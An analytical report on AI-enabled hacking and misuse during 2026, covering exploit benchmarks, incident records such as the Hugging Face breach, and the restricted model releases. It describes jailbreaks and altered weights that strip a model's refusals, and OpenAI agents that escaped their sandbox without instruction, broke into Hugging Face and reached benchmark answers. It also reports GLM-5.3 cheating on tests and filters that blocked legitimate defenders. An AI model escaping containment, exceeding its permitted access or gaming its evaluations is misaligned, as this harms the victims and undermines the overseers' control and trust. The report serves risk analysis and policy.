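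They repeated the test with 21 patches for the core of Windows. This was harder because Microsoft doesn't publish the source code. Mythos Preview built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. No other model built any. Microsoft had rated one of the eight flaws as unlikely to be exploited, on the assumption that attackers are humans with limited time.

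Both tests left out important parts of an attack. The Firefox exploits worked against the JavaScript engine on its own, while the full browser has further barriers that stop a malicious page from reaching the rest of the computer. The Windows exploits work only if the attacker can already run programs on the machine. Xiao and colleagues also told the model which patches fixed security flaws, so it didn't have to pick them out from hundreds of ordinary changes.

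They concluded that one person without specialised expertise could now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon. The tests support the claim about speed better than the claim about expertise. Specialists at Anthropic chose the flaws, built the testing environment and checked the results, and no beginners took part. A trial that gave beginners the same patches, with and without a model, would test the claim about expertise directly.

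### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

In June the best model for this work was available only to organisations that Anthropic had approved. Two months later Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). At launch Z.ai limited access to selected security partners, but anyone can now download the weights.

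The September report by Fasano and colleagues, which described GLM-5.3 as able to build complete attacks, compared it with Mythos Preview on known flaws in Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 built a full exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. On a separate Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had failed at all of them.

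Anthropic's researchers also worked alongside the model. In one session, GLM-5.3 spent about a day finding unknown flaws in a browser and combining them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention. In another, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into an exploit after 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of its own work, which cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. These were single sessions, so the figures show what is possible rather than what is typical. The people involved were also security researchers, and a beginner might not get the same results even with days of effort.

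The other half of the report covers safeguards. GLM-5.3 refused when the researchers openly stated a malicious purpose, but simple workarounds succeeded between 64% and 100% of the time. The highest figure was for a copy that Anthropic had altered. On two standard sets of harmful requests, altering the model cut its refusals from over 90% to 2 or 3% while preserving most of its general scientific ability. Other developers had published altered copies within days of the launch. None of these methods worked against the protected versions of Claude. The comparison is uneven because outsiders can't alter a model whose weights they don't have, but this is the difference Anthropic wants to show.

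Ahmed (2026), in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, gave reasons for scepticism: Anthropic sells a competing product, altered versions of open-weight models were already common, and a model of this size needs a lot of computing power. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to look for independent evidence. CAISI had assessed GLM-5.3 twelve days earlier and called it the most capable open-weight model yet at hacking, and Anthropic's findings broadly agreed. The cost of hardware is a weaker objection, because an attacker can rent computers.

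Altered models were already common, which affects the marginal risk. If criminals could already use an unrestricted GLM-5.2, then the harm GLM-5.3 adds comes from its greater skill, not its weak refusals. Fasano and colleagues have evidence of greater skill, since the newer model sometimes completed tasks that the older one failed. They didn't measure how much more attackers would achieve with GLM-5.3 than with the tools they already had.

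Some experts argue that openness also makes software safer, because many people can look for flaws and repair them. Closed models can also hinder defenders. *MIT Technology Review Examines Debate Over Open-Weight AI Models* reports that after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face analysed the attack with an open model because its questions had triggered closed models' safety filters. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders. Approved defenders in Anthropic's restricted programme had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

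Testers also have to check how a model got its results, because a model that cheats gets credit for a skill it may not have. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could carry out multi-stage attacks, but the model broke its instructions in separate tests (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Xiao and colleagues guarded against cheating by rerunning each Windows exploit on a fresh machine and looking for tricks.

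### Epoch AI's test of Firefox

A month after Anthropic's report, Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 on the patch gap in a more realistic setting. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that the model built working attacks on six Firefox releases, using about $1,000 of computing power for each. If one of Firefox's 200 million users had just opened the attacker's page, the attacker could have read files on their computer and stolen saved passwords.

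Epoch gave GLM-5.3 the current version of Firefox, some simple tools and the information that was public on the day of the release. It told the model to look for fixes that had not yet reached users and gave it no more help, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). Mozilla describes such fixes as ordinary improvements to avoid drawing attention to them, but GLM-5.3 recognised which ones mattered for security. The six releases included every version current between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each attack took 12 to 48 hours to build.

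This test was harder than Anthropic's in June in that GLM-5.3 had to find the security fixes itself and its attack had to get through all the full browser's defences. But GLM-5.3 could choose the most promising flaws, which made its task easier, whereas Xiao and colleagues scored Mythos Preview on all 18 patches they had selected. The two tests therefore can't show which model is better.

The six successes out of six are also less general than they sound. *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026) reports that every attack relied partly on the same flaw to escape the closed-off part of the browser that displays web pages. Mozilla had not published a fix for this flaw, so GLM-5.3 had to discover it anew each time. Epoch reported the flaw, and Mozilla closed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, so an attacker would now need another way out. The result therefore reflects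 both exploiting published fixes and finding an unknown flaw, and the published fixes alone might not have been enough.

Epoch couldn't reproduce the attack on Chrome after spending about $100,000. Better defences can evidently make a large difference, though a stronger model might succeed.

Mozilla has already moved its small updates from roughly monthly to weekly. If a fix becomes public just after one weekly update, it reaches users seven days later. An attacker who needs two days to build an exploit would still have five days to use it, plus however long people take to restart their browsers. Closing the gap completely would mean publishing a fix only when users can install it, which is difficult for a project that develops its code in public. Epoch also advises developers not to publish several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws.

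### From a test to real harm

The tests compare models against different baselines, so some provide more evidence about marginal risk than others. The table also lists what an attacker would still have to do.

| Test | Comparison | What the test left out |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trial, from Hong and colleagues | People with ordinary internet access | Obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the separate tasks into one project |
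| Computer-based trial, from Zhang and colleagues | People with ordinary internet access, and experts | All practical work |
| Worst-case test of gpt-oss, from OpenAI | A closed model and other open-weight models | Real users and practical work |
| Patches for Firefox and Windows, from Xiao and colleagues | Other Claude models | Other browser defences or a first way into the machine, and then finding victims and avoiding detection |
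| Six releases of Firefox, from Ament and colleagues | The same kind of attack on Chrome | Getting people to open the page, avoiding detection and using what was stolen |

Only the two biology trials measured what people could do without AI. For hacking, the best available baseline is the historical record, in which exploits for patched flaws often took weeks to build. Building one in a day or two for $1,000 is a large change. It matters most to people who understand how to run an attack but could never have written the exploit. Skilled government hackers could already write their own, so they mainly gain speed and volume.

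An exploit is also easier to reuse than a laboratory skill. Once built, it can work on every computer that lacks the fix. If an exploit that took $1,000 of computing to build reached 10,000 people before the update did, the computing cost would be ten cents a victim. Growing cells is a skill that each person must learn, even with a chatbot's help. A modest uplift in biology therefore spreads more slowly, though a single success with a dangerous virus could do far more damage than any browser exploit.

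The remaining steps are easier in hacking than in biology. Criminals already know how to attract people to a web page and sell stolen passwords, and Epoch's test required no rare materials or equipment. In November 2026 Google reported finding an AI system that compared old and patched versions of website software and attacked real sites without human direction, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*. In biology, someone with a good plan would still need materials, equipment and months of practical work, each of which gives suppliers or the police a chance to notice.

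## Recorded incidents of misuse, failure and defence

Criminals, spies and propagandists have used language models against real victims, mostly to do familiar work faster. Most known cases involve closed models, because their developers can search their own records for misuse. Nobody keeps such records for downloaded models. The best-documented harm from downloaded models is sexual images of real people.

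### Attacks through closed models

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) described a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. Claude helped to break in, choose what to steal and write the threats. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. In a second case, someone with only basic coding skills used Claude to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, and sold it to other criminals. This is the clearest example of a model supplying a skill that a criminal lacked. In a third, North Korean workers used Claude to get jobs at American companies under false identities.

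That November Anthropic reported an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations, which it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group got into a few of them after telling Claude it was doing legitimate security testing. Claude Code carried out up to 90% of the tactical steps, according to the certification company AI CERTs, which also noted that the account had little independent validation. People still chose the targets and approved the main steps, and Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, which slowed them down.

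Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026. The company picked the most notable cases for the report, so they aren't typical of misuse. Anthropic is also the main source for all six cases in the table.

| Who acted | How they got access | What Claude did | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies with apparent links to the state | Claude Code | Ran phishing and rewrote malicious software whenever security products detected it | Targeted over 20 organisations and took email from at least eight |
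| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Partly through keys stolen from victims | Searched for exposed passwords, broke in and copied data | In one case, took data from about 200 customers of a single software company |
| One French-speaking activist | Stolen keys, for a month | Wrote attacks and built a search engine for stolen personal data | Got into at least 14 of 42 political and related targets |
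| A weapons team in northern Yemen | Claude Code, with the purpose hidden | Wrote guidance software for rockets | Test-fired a rocket, apparently without success |
| A Chinese app studio | Resellers that evaded Anthropic's regional ban | Ran more than 4,700 fake dating profiles | Chatted with at least 25,000 people in two weeks |
| A bird flu researcher outside the US | An American server that hid the researcher's location | Helped to plan experiments and analyse data | A plan in its early stages |

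The activist's campaign is strong evidence that AI can replace labour, since one person did work that would previously have taken a team. The ShinyHunters case is harder to interpret because the group was already known for large thefts. The most visible change is speed, as one of the group's affiliates went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

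Anthropic found that the hacking operations relied on stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched machines, and that none depended on an entirely new technique. The activist also exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software. None of the attacks used Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's strongest models. This is encouraging but weak evidence that their safeguards work, because Fable had been on sale for only about two of the nine months.

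Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, reports Google's finding that attackers broke into a cloud system and used a coding chatbot to plan, build and run a mass theft of passwords in under six hours. Google has also reported the first program it believes someone developed with AI to exploit a previously unknown software flaw. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google may have found it in time to prevent that.

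AI has made propaganda easier to write, but it has not made it easier to find an audience. A French advertising agency used Claude to help fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and most of those that Anthropic identified attracted little attention. The most effective campaign that OpenAI has found used AI much less. In it, Russian operatives posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. A Polish news report on one event prompted a member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on Bandera's admirers, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026).

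The operatives mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, so it added little to the deception itself. A separate Iranian campaign benefited more. It used ChatGPT to polish articles attributed to seven invented journalists and pitch them to real news outlets, which published nearly 100 of them.

### What a developer can see and stop

A developer can ban accounts or tighten filters only on its own service. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to write malware or other attack tools, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

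Banned users often come back. In May 2026 Anthropic's filters blocked a grant application for research that could make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The company traced it to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days and later changed the platform so that questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm, and such research can also help people develop vaccines.

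Criminals can also get around a ban by using stolen access. If they use a company's stolen API key, they look like that company to the developer, and the company pays the bill. According to Mitchell, Google found that average prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled in 2026.

Safeguards still limited the help that users got in some cases. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models confined the bird flu researcher to two of its weakest, and the company judged that those two gave mainly clerical help. A provider that sees only part of a project is less likely to stop it. The team in Yemen divided its work among many sessions to hide its purpose, and by the time Anthropic banned its accounts, the team had built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

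Safeguards can also deter distillation. Anthropic accuses Z.ai of collecting another American company's answers to hacking problems before releasing GLM-5.3. Z.ai had first tried Fable, but gave up because of Fable's safeguards. If the accusation is accurate, it weakens the argument that Z.ai developed GLM-5.3's hacking skill independently. It also means a closed developer's safeguards can protect its own model while a rival learns from a less protected one.

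### Criminal interest in open-weight models

About a week after Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get round its refusals. In some cases they only had to claim they wanted to protect their company from attack, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. The model, which is free to download, could replace the stolen keys and specially made malicious chatbots that criminals had been paying for.

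These conversations are evidence of interest, not of successful attacks. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios that much of the AI-written malware found so far wasn't very good, and that few criminals had the skill to use AI on a large scale.

There is firmer evidence that attackers have used an older open-weight model. The AI Track's *Threat Actors Manipulating AI to 'Enhance All Stages' of Malicious Attacks* reports that in November 2025 Google described at least five malware families that called on AI models to write or disguise code during an attack. The models included Gemini and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder. The malware that used Qwen belonged to a Russian military hacking group and reached the model through an online service, where it could have left records.

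### Sexual deepfakes

Downloadable image models have done clearer harm. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford searched the hosting sites Civitai and Hugging Face for image models adapted to depict a particular real person. They found almost 35,000, which users had downloaded nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Of these models, 96% depicted women, from celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers, and many were labelled in ways that suggested sexual use.

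Making such a version takes as few as 20 photographs, 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. The person adapting the model trains a small add-on file without changing the original weights. Download counts don't measure the number of victims or images, since one person can download many files and make thousands of pictures with each. But this is a direct case of open weights giving ordinary people an ability that once took skill with editing software.

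The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, counted 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in one month of 2023. Its analysts examined the 11,108 most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke British law. Offenders could legally download everything they needed and then work offline, where nobody could detect them. Some had adapted models to produce new images of children whose abuse was already on record. The foundation found 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, compared with 13 the year before. Better searching may explain part of that increase, and the count doesn't separate videos made with open models from those made with closed ones.

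Ordinary people can be victims of AI misuse. In 2024 a Spanish youth court sentenced 15 schoolchildren to a year's probation for making and sharing fake nude images of girls at their schools. They used an app, so they didn't need to know how to run a model.

Closed services can cause the same harm. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that xAI's Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days around the start of 2026. xAI then restricted the feature that generated them.

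### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. No person had told them to do so. According to Tech Wire Asia (2026), the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype, with reduced security restrictions.

The test environment had no direct internet connection, but the agents got out through an unknown flaw in a server that supplied it with software packages. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the first recovered action was on 9 July, the agents entered Hugging Face's working systems on 11 July, and the company cut them off on 13 July. By then they had taken 17,613 recorded actions.

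According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the AI agents got in by uploading a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploads, which let them run their own code. They then collected passwords and keys, which they used to move through several groups of machines. The material they reached included solutions to the benchmark on which OpenAI was testing them.

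The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered any public models or datasets.

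Hugging Face didn't know whose agents were responsible for the breach when it announced it on 16 July. It suspected either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model. OpenAI disclosed its role five days later. OpenAI (2026) says it brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check what had happened, and the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour.

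An AI system that sorts security alerts helped Hugging Face's defenders notice the intrusion. When they then tried to analyse the attackers' records, the leading closed, hosted models blocked the work because the records were full of real attack code. The team instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen passwords in the records from leaving the company.

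Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 with the analysis after the attack, not with detecting or expelling the agents, though news reports often say the model fought off the attack. The company also wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

The case is useful to supporters of open weights because restrictions on the public would not have prevented it. The agents came from a closed developer, and one of the models was available only inside that company. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. The defender in this case got the help it needed from a model it could use without permission.

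The same facts are also a reason to delay the public release of models this capable. If agents with no malicious instructions could do this much damage, someone who directed similar agents at a hospital might do more. Defenders don't necessarily need open weights. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its programme for approved cyber defenders. Approval before the attack might have solved the problem, but a company can't apply to every developer in advance, and Hugging Face might still not have wanted to send its stolen passwords to an outside service.

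Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that systems which stop one attack can help prevent millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Henry Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI considers this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Hugging Face's own defence supports Delangue's view of what skilled defenders can do, but it is weaker evidence of what most organisations would manage. The company had AI specialists and its own hardware, and still took two days to remove the agents from its systems.

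### How much the incident record can prove

Recorded incidents are not enough to tell whether criminals prefer closed or open-weight models. Suppose 1,000 criminals use each kind. If developers of closed models catch 20% of the criminals using them, and investigators identify the model used by 1% of the criminals with open-weight models, there will be 200 known cases for closed models and ten for open ones. Google has a wider view than most developers because its subsidiary Mandiant investigates breaches at other companies. But an investigator who finds AI-written code often can't tell which model wrote it.

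Victims may keep quiet out of embarrassment or fear of lawsuits. Successful defences are probably under-reported too, since an attack that fails early rarely makes the news. Counts of banned accounts depend on how hard a company looks for misuse, so a rise can mean more misuse or better detection.

Unlike the biology trials, incident reports have no comparison group. Anthropic estimates how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of an attack, but it can't observe the same criminals working without AI. The attackers' own accounts are also unreliable. The Russian operatives in Latin America asked ChatGPT to find events they could claim credit for, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

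Nearly everyone who publishes these reports also has something to sell. Anthropic concludes from its biology cases that developers should offer the most advanced biological abilities only to trusted users, a policy that favours companies with closed models. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and Google sells security services. Their facts can still be right, and some have outside support. Microsoft, for example, separately described the Russian spies' method of stealing data through hotel Wi-Fi. The account of the Hugging Face breach is unusually strong because OpenAI admitted something that damaged its own reputation, and Hugging Face had its own records.

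No public investigation has shown that access to an AI model made a mass-casualty attack possible, though some violent attackers have used chatbots. Police said that a man who blew up a vehicle in Las Vegas in January 2025, injuring seven people, had asked ChatGPT about explosives. In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had banned an account belonging to the shooter about eight months earlier. Neither case shows that the attacker needed the model.

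The absence of a proven case is only weak evidence of safety. If public access caused one such attack every ten years on average, there would still be a 67% chance of seeing none in the four years since ChatGPT's launch. The models available for most of that time were also much less capable than those on sale at the end of 2026.

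## The restricted model releases of 2026

Between April and November 2026, several developers held back, filtered, delayed or withdrew their strongest models, mainly because hackers could misuse them. These decisions are a useful test of Toner's idea that a delay gives defenders time to prepare, though nobody designed them as an experiment and there was no control group.

### April: a model for selected defenders

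On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it off public sale because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It shared the model through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. All of them were meant to use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable one. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

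The restriction failed on a small scale on its first day, 7 April, when a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to the model. They kept using it, but not for hacking, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). They apparently got in through one of Anthropic's suppliers. Tech Brew (2026) noted that they had the model before CISA, the US agency that helps protect critical infrastructure from hackers.

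European banks and governments were the most prominent groups without access. Several large American banks had the model in April, while European ones waited for Anthropic's security checks. Joachim Nagel, the head of Germany's central bank, wanted all institutions to have it, according to Cyprus Mail (2026). The Next Web's *Europe's finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks* reported that no European government had access in early May, and that the White House had spent weeks blocking Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations. US officials feared misuse and doubted that the controls and monitoring for a larger group were in place yet. America's National Security Agency was already using the model.

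Not every regulator wanted faster access. Switzerland's FINMA warned that giving banks the model immediately could overwhelm their security teams.

### Mozilla's 423 fixes

Mozilla used Mythos Preview to make Firefox more secure and fixed 423 security bugs in the browser in April 2026, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. It had fixed 20 to 30 a month throughout 2025 and 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, so the April total was roughly equal to that of the previous 14 months combined.

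Mythos Preview found nearly three-quarters of the 423 bugs. Mozilla fixed 271 of these in Firefox 150 and about 37 in other releases. Other AI models found about 37 more, and the rest came from outside reports and older methods, such as feeding the browser random input. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, meaning that normal browsing, such as visiting a web page, could trigger them. An attacker would usually have to combine several such bugs to take over the browser.

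The new model accounts for only part of the increase. Mozilla had already built a system that told a model where to look, required a working test to confirm each bug and removed duplicates. It first ran the system on Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy, and found serious bugs with that model too. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. A volunteer project with the same model but no such system or staff would probably have fixed far fewer bugs.

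### How big the jump was

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview, separating skill at exploiting flaws from skill at finding them. It found a clear jump in exploiting known flaws. Across about 15 benchmarks, the model was seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they had seen results from an early version of Mythos Preview or from tests too easy to separate them.

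The gain in finding flaws was much less certain. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also sharply increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used data-transfer program that its developers had already checked with other AI tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered.

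The model may also have reduced the skill users need to find flaws. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) cites one person who said it found more flaws from simpler instructions than earlier models did. If so, the restriction mattered more for keeping the model from amateurs than from experts, who could already get good results from older models.

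### June: a public version and a government order

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many rivals would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It also wrote that, as far as it knew, no developer had yet built safeguards good enough for a public release.

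One week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with filters it considered strong enough, while approved defenders got Mythos 5. Anthropic had set the filters to block many harmless requests as well, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The department's letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

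The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had bypassed Fable 5's filters and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the work with other models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same code, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the bypass added almost no risk. However, Anthropic was defending its own product, and according to Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, the White House adviser David Sacks blamed the company for refusing to fix the problem on the government's terms.

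About 100 American organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the order. Anthropic also added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it blocks ordinary programming requests more often as well. Some users complained that the restored model refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

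### Other models during the shutdown

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 while Fable 5 was off, on 16 June according to CAISI (2026) or 13 June, the day after the order, according to Sivesind. Sivesind argues that the restrictions failed a serious test because GLM-5.2, a free Chinese model, had matched Mythos at finding bugs. But the cited test, by the security company Semgrep, compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Code, not Mythos, and covered only one type of flaw. GLM-5.2 scored 39% and Claude Code 32 to 37%. In broader government tests, GLM-5.2 matched the hacking ability of Opus 4.6, a model from February.

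GLM-5.2 therefore didn't cancel out the restriction on Mythos, but it showed that an American order can do little about a model that a foreign company gives away.

OpenAI already reserved its most permissive hacking tools for people it had vetted, while the public used the ordinary model. With GPT-5.6, at the government's request, it first gave the whole model only to selected partners, then released it more widely in July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal." Restricting a whole model also delays uses unrelated to hacking, such as teaching or office work.

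### August to November: Chinese developers set limits

In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back its weights for two weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards and let selected security partners test it. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own tests, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 78.0% for Mythos 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

The delay provided incomplete protection. Z.ai released the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, while it was still holding back the full model. Once the full weights were out, users could also remove any safeguards the company had added in those two weeks. The partners' head start was probably more useful than the added safeguards. According to Axios, Z.ai claimed that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, and it offered to scan open-source projects for their developers.

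Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October, less capable of hacking by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model therefore failed twice as much of the test, but its predecessor had scored only 33%, so the filtering gave up about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Unlike a delay, this limit doesn't expire on a set date, although someone with enough computing power could train the missing skills back in.

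In October, Anthropic gave more vetted security teams access to models with reduced safeguards (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams*, 2026). By November, security teams and life scientists could apply to use Mythos 5.2.

### How much time the restrictions bought

The table counts from the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April.

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access | Days since 7 April |
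|---|---|---|
| 2 June | About 150 more approved organisations, to Mythos Preview | 56 |
| 9 June | The public, to Fable 5 with its filters | 63 |
| Late August, as planned | Anyone, to the weights of GLM-5.3 | About 140 |

Defenders therefore had about two months before the public could use Anthropic's new class of model, and nearly five before anyone could download a model that built complete attacks and had removable safeguards. Mythos 5 was still well ahead of GLM-5.3 at exploiting flaws, so defenders had longer to prepare for its most advanced abilities. Even so, part of what Anthropic had expected to take 6 to 12 months from June took less than three.

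Not all of this time came from the restriction, since Z.ai needed months to develop GLM-5.3 regardless. Anthropic's decision prevented attackers from using Mythos itself as early as April, before the company had built its stronger filters. It may also have slowed rivals by denying them the model's answers for distillation, but nobody outside the companies can tell by how much.

The June order probably achieved very little. It made Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed available, and Anthropic said they could do everything described in the Amazon report.

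### Whether defenders used the time

Large companies found flaws quickly. Most Glasswing partners found hundreds of serious flaws in the first month, according to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. By October the programme had verified at least 129,000 flaws, but that total doesn't show how many had been fixed.

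Anthropic scanned open-source software itself, and there is a public record of the flaws found. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, reproduces the company's figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November. The figures include flaws that other Claude models found.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
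| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws with a known fix | 97 | 629 |
| Flaws without a known fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a known fix doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled. Even if all 629 fixes had gone to flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those flaws would still have had no known fix more than five months later.

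Some of these reports didn't need a fix. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them straight to the developers without an outside check, so they may include false alarms. Developers also sometimes fix a bug without announcing it. Many flaws were less serious than Claude judged. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that among flaws rated by both Claude and the developers, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the developers called only 51.3% high or critical.

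The number of fixes is also in dispute. In September, Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, could find only 202 in Anthropic's detailed public list, while Anthropic claimed 421 on its dashboard. By November, Garrity had found 217 and Anthropic claimed 629, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic keeps many details secret until users have had time to update, which is sensible but means outsiders cannot check the larger figure. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, had already complained that the company was asking people to take its results on trust.

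By either count, too few people were available to check and repair code. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Companies that repaired their own code moved much faster. In three weeks, business customers of a new Anthropic tool used Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to fix more than 2,100 flaws, over three times the number of known open-source fixes by November. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula treats finding a flaw as equal to fixing it, so it overstates what a head start achieves. For open-source software, more money for maintainers might have helped more during the head start than wider access to the model.

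### Who bore the cost

Exclusion did the most harm to organisations that run important systems but weren't on Anthropic's list. A bank outside the programme couldn't search its own software with the best tool, although it benefited when Microsoft or Mozilla fixed products it used. British banks still had no access in late May, according to GARP, an association of risk managers, and banks of all sizes had raised the problem with the US Federal Reserve.

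The backlog of unfixed flaws gives some support to FINMA's warning that access can produce more findings than people can handle. The backlog is a weaker argument for excluding a large bank, because the bank can pay staff to fix its own code.

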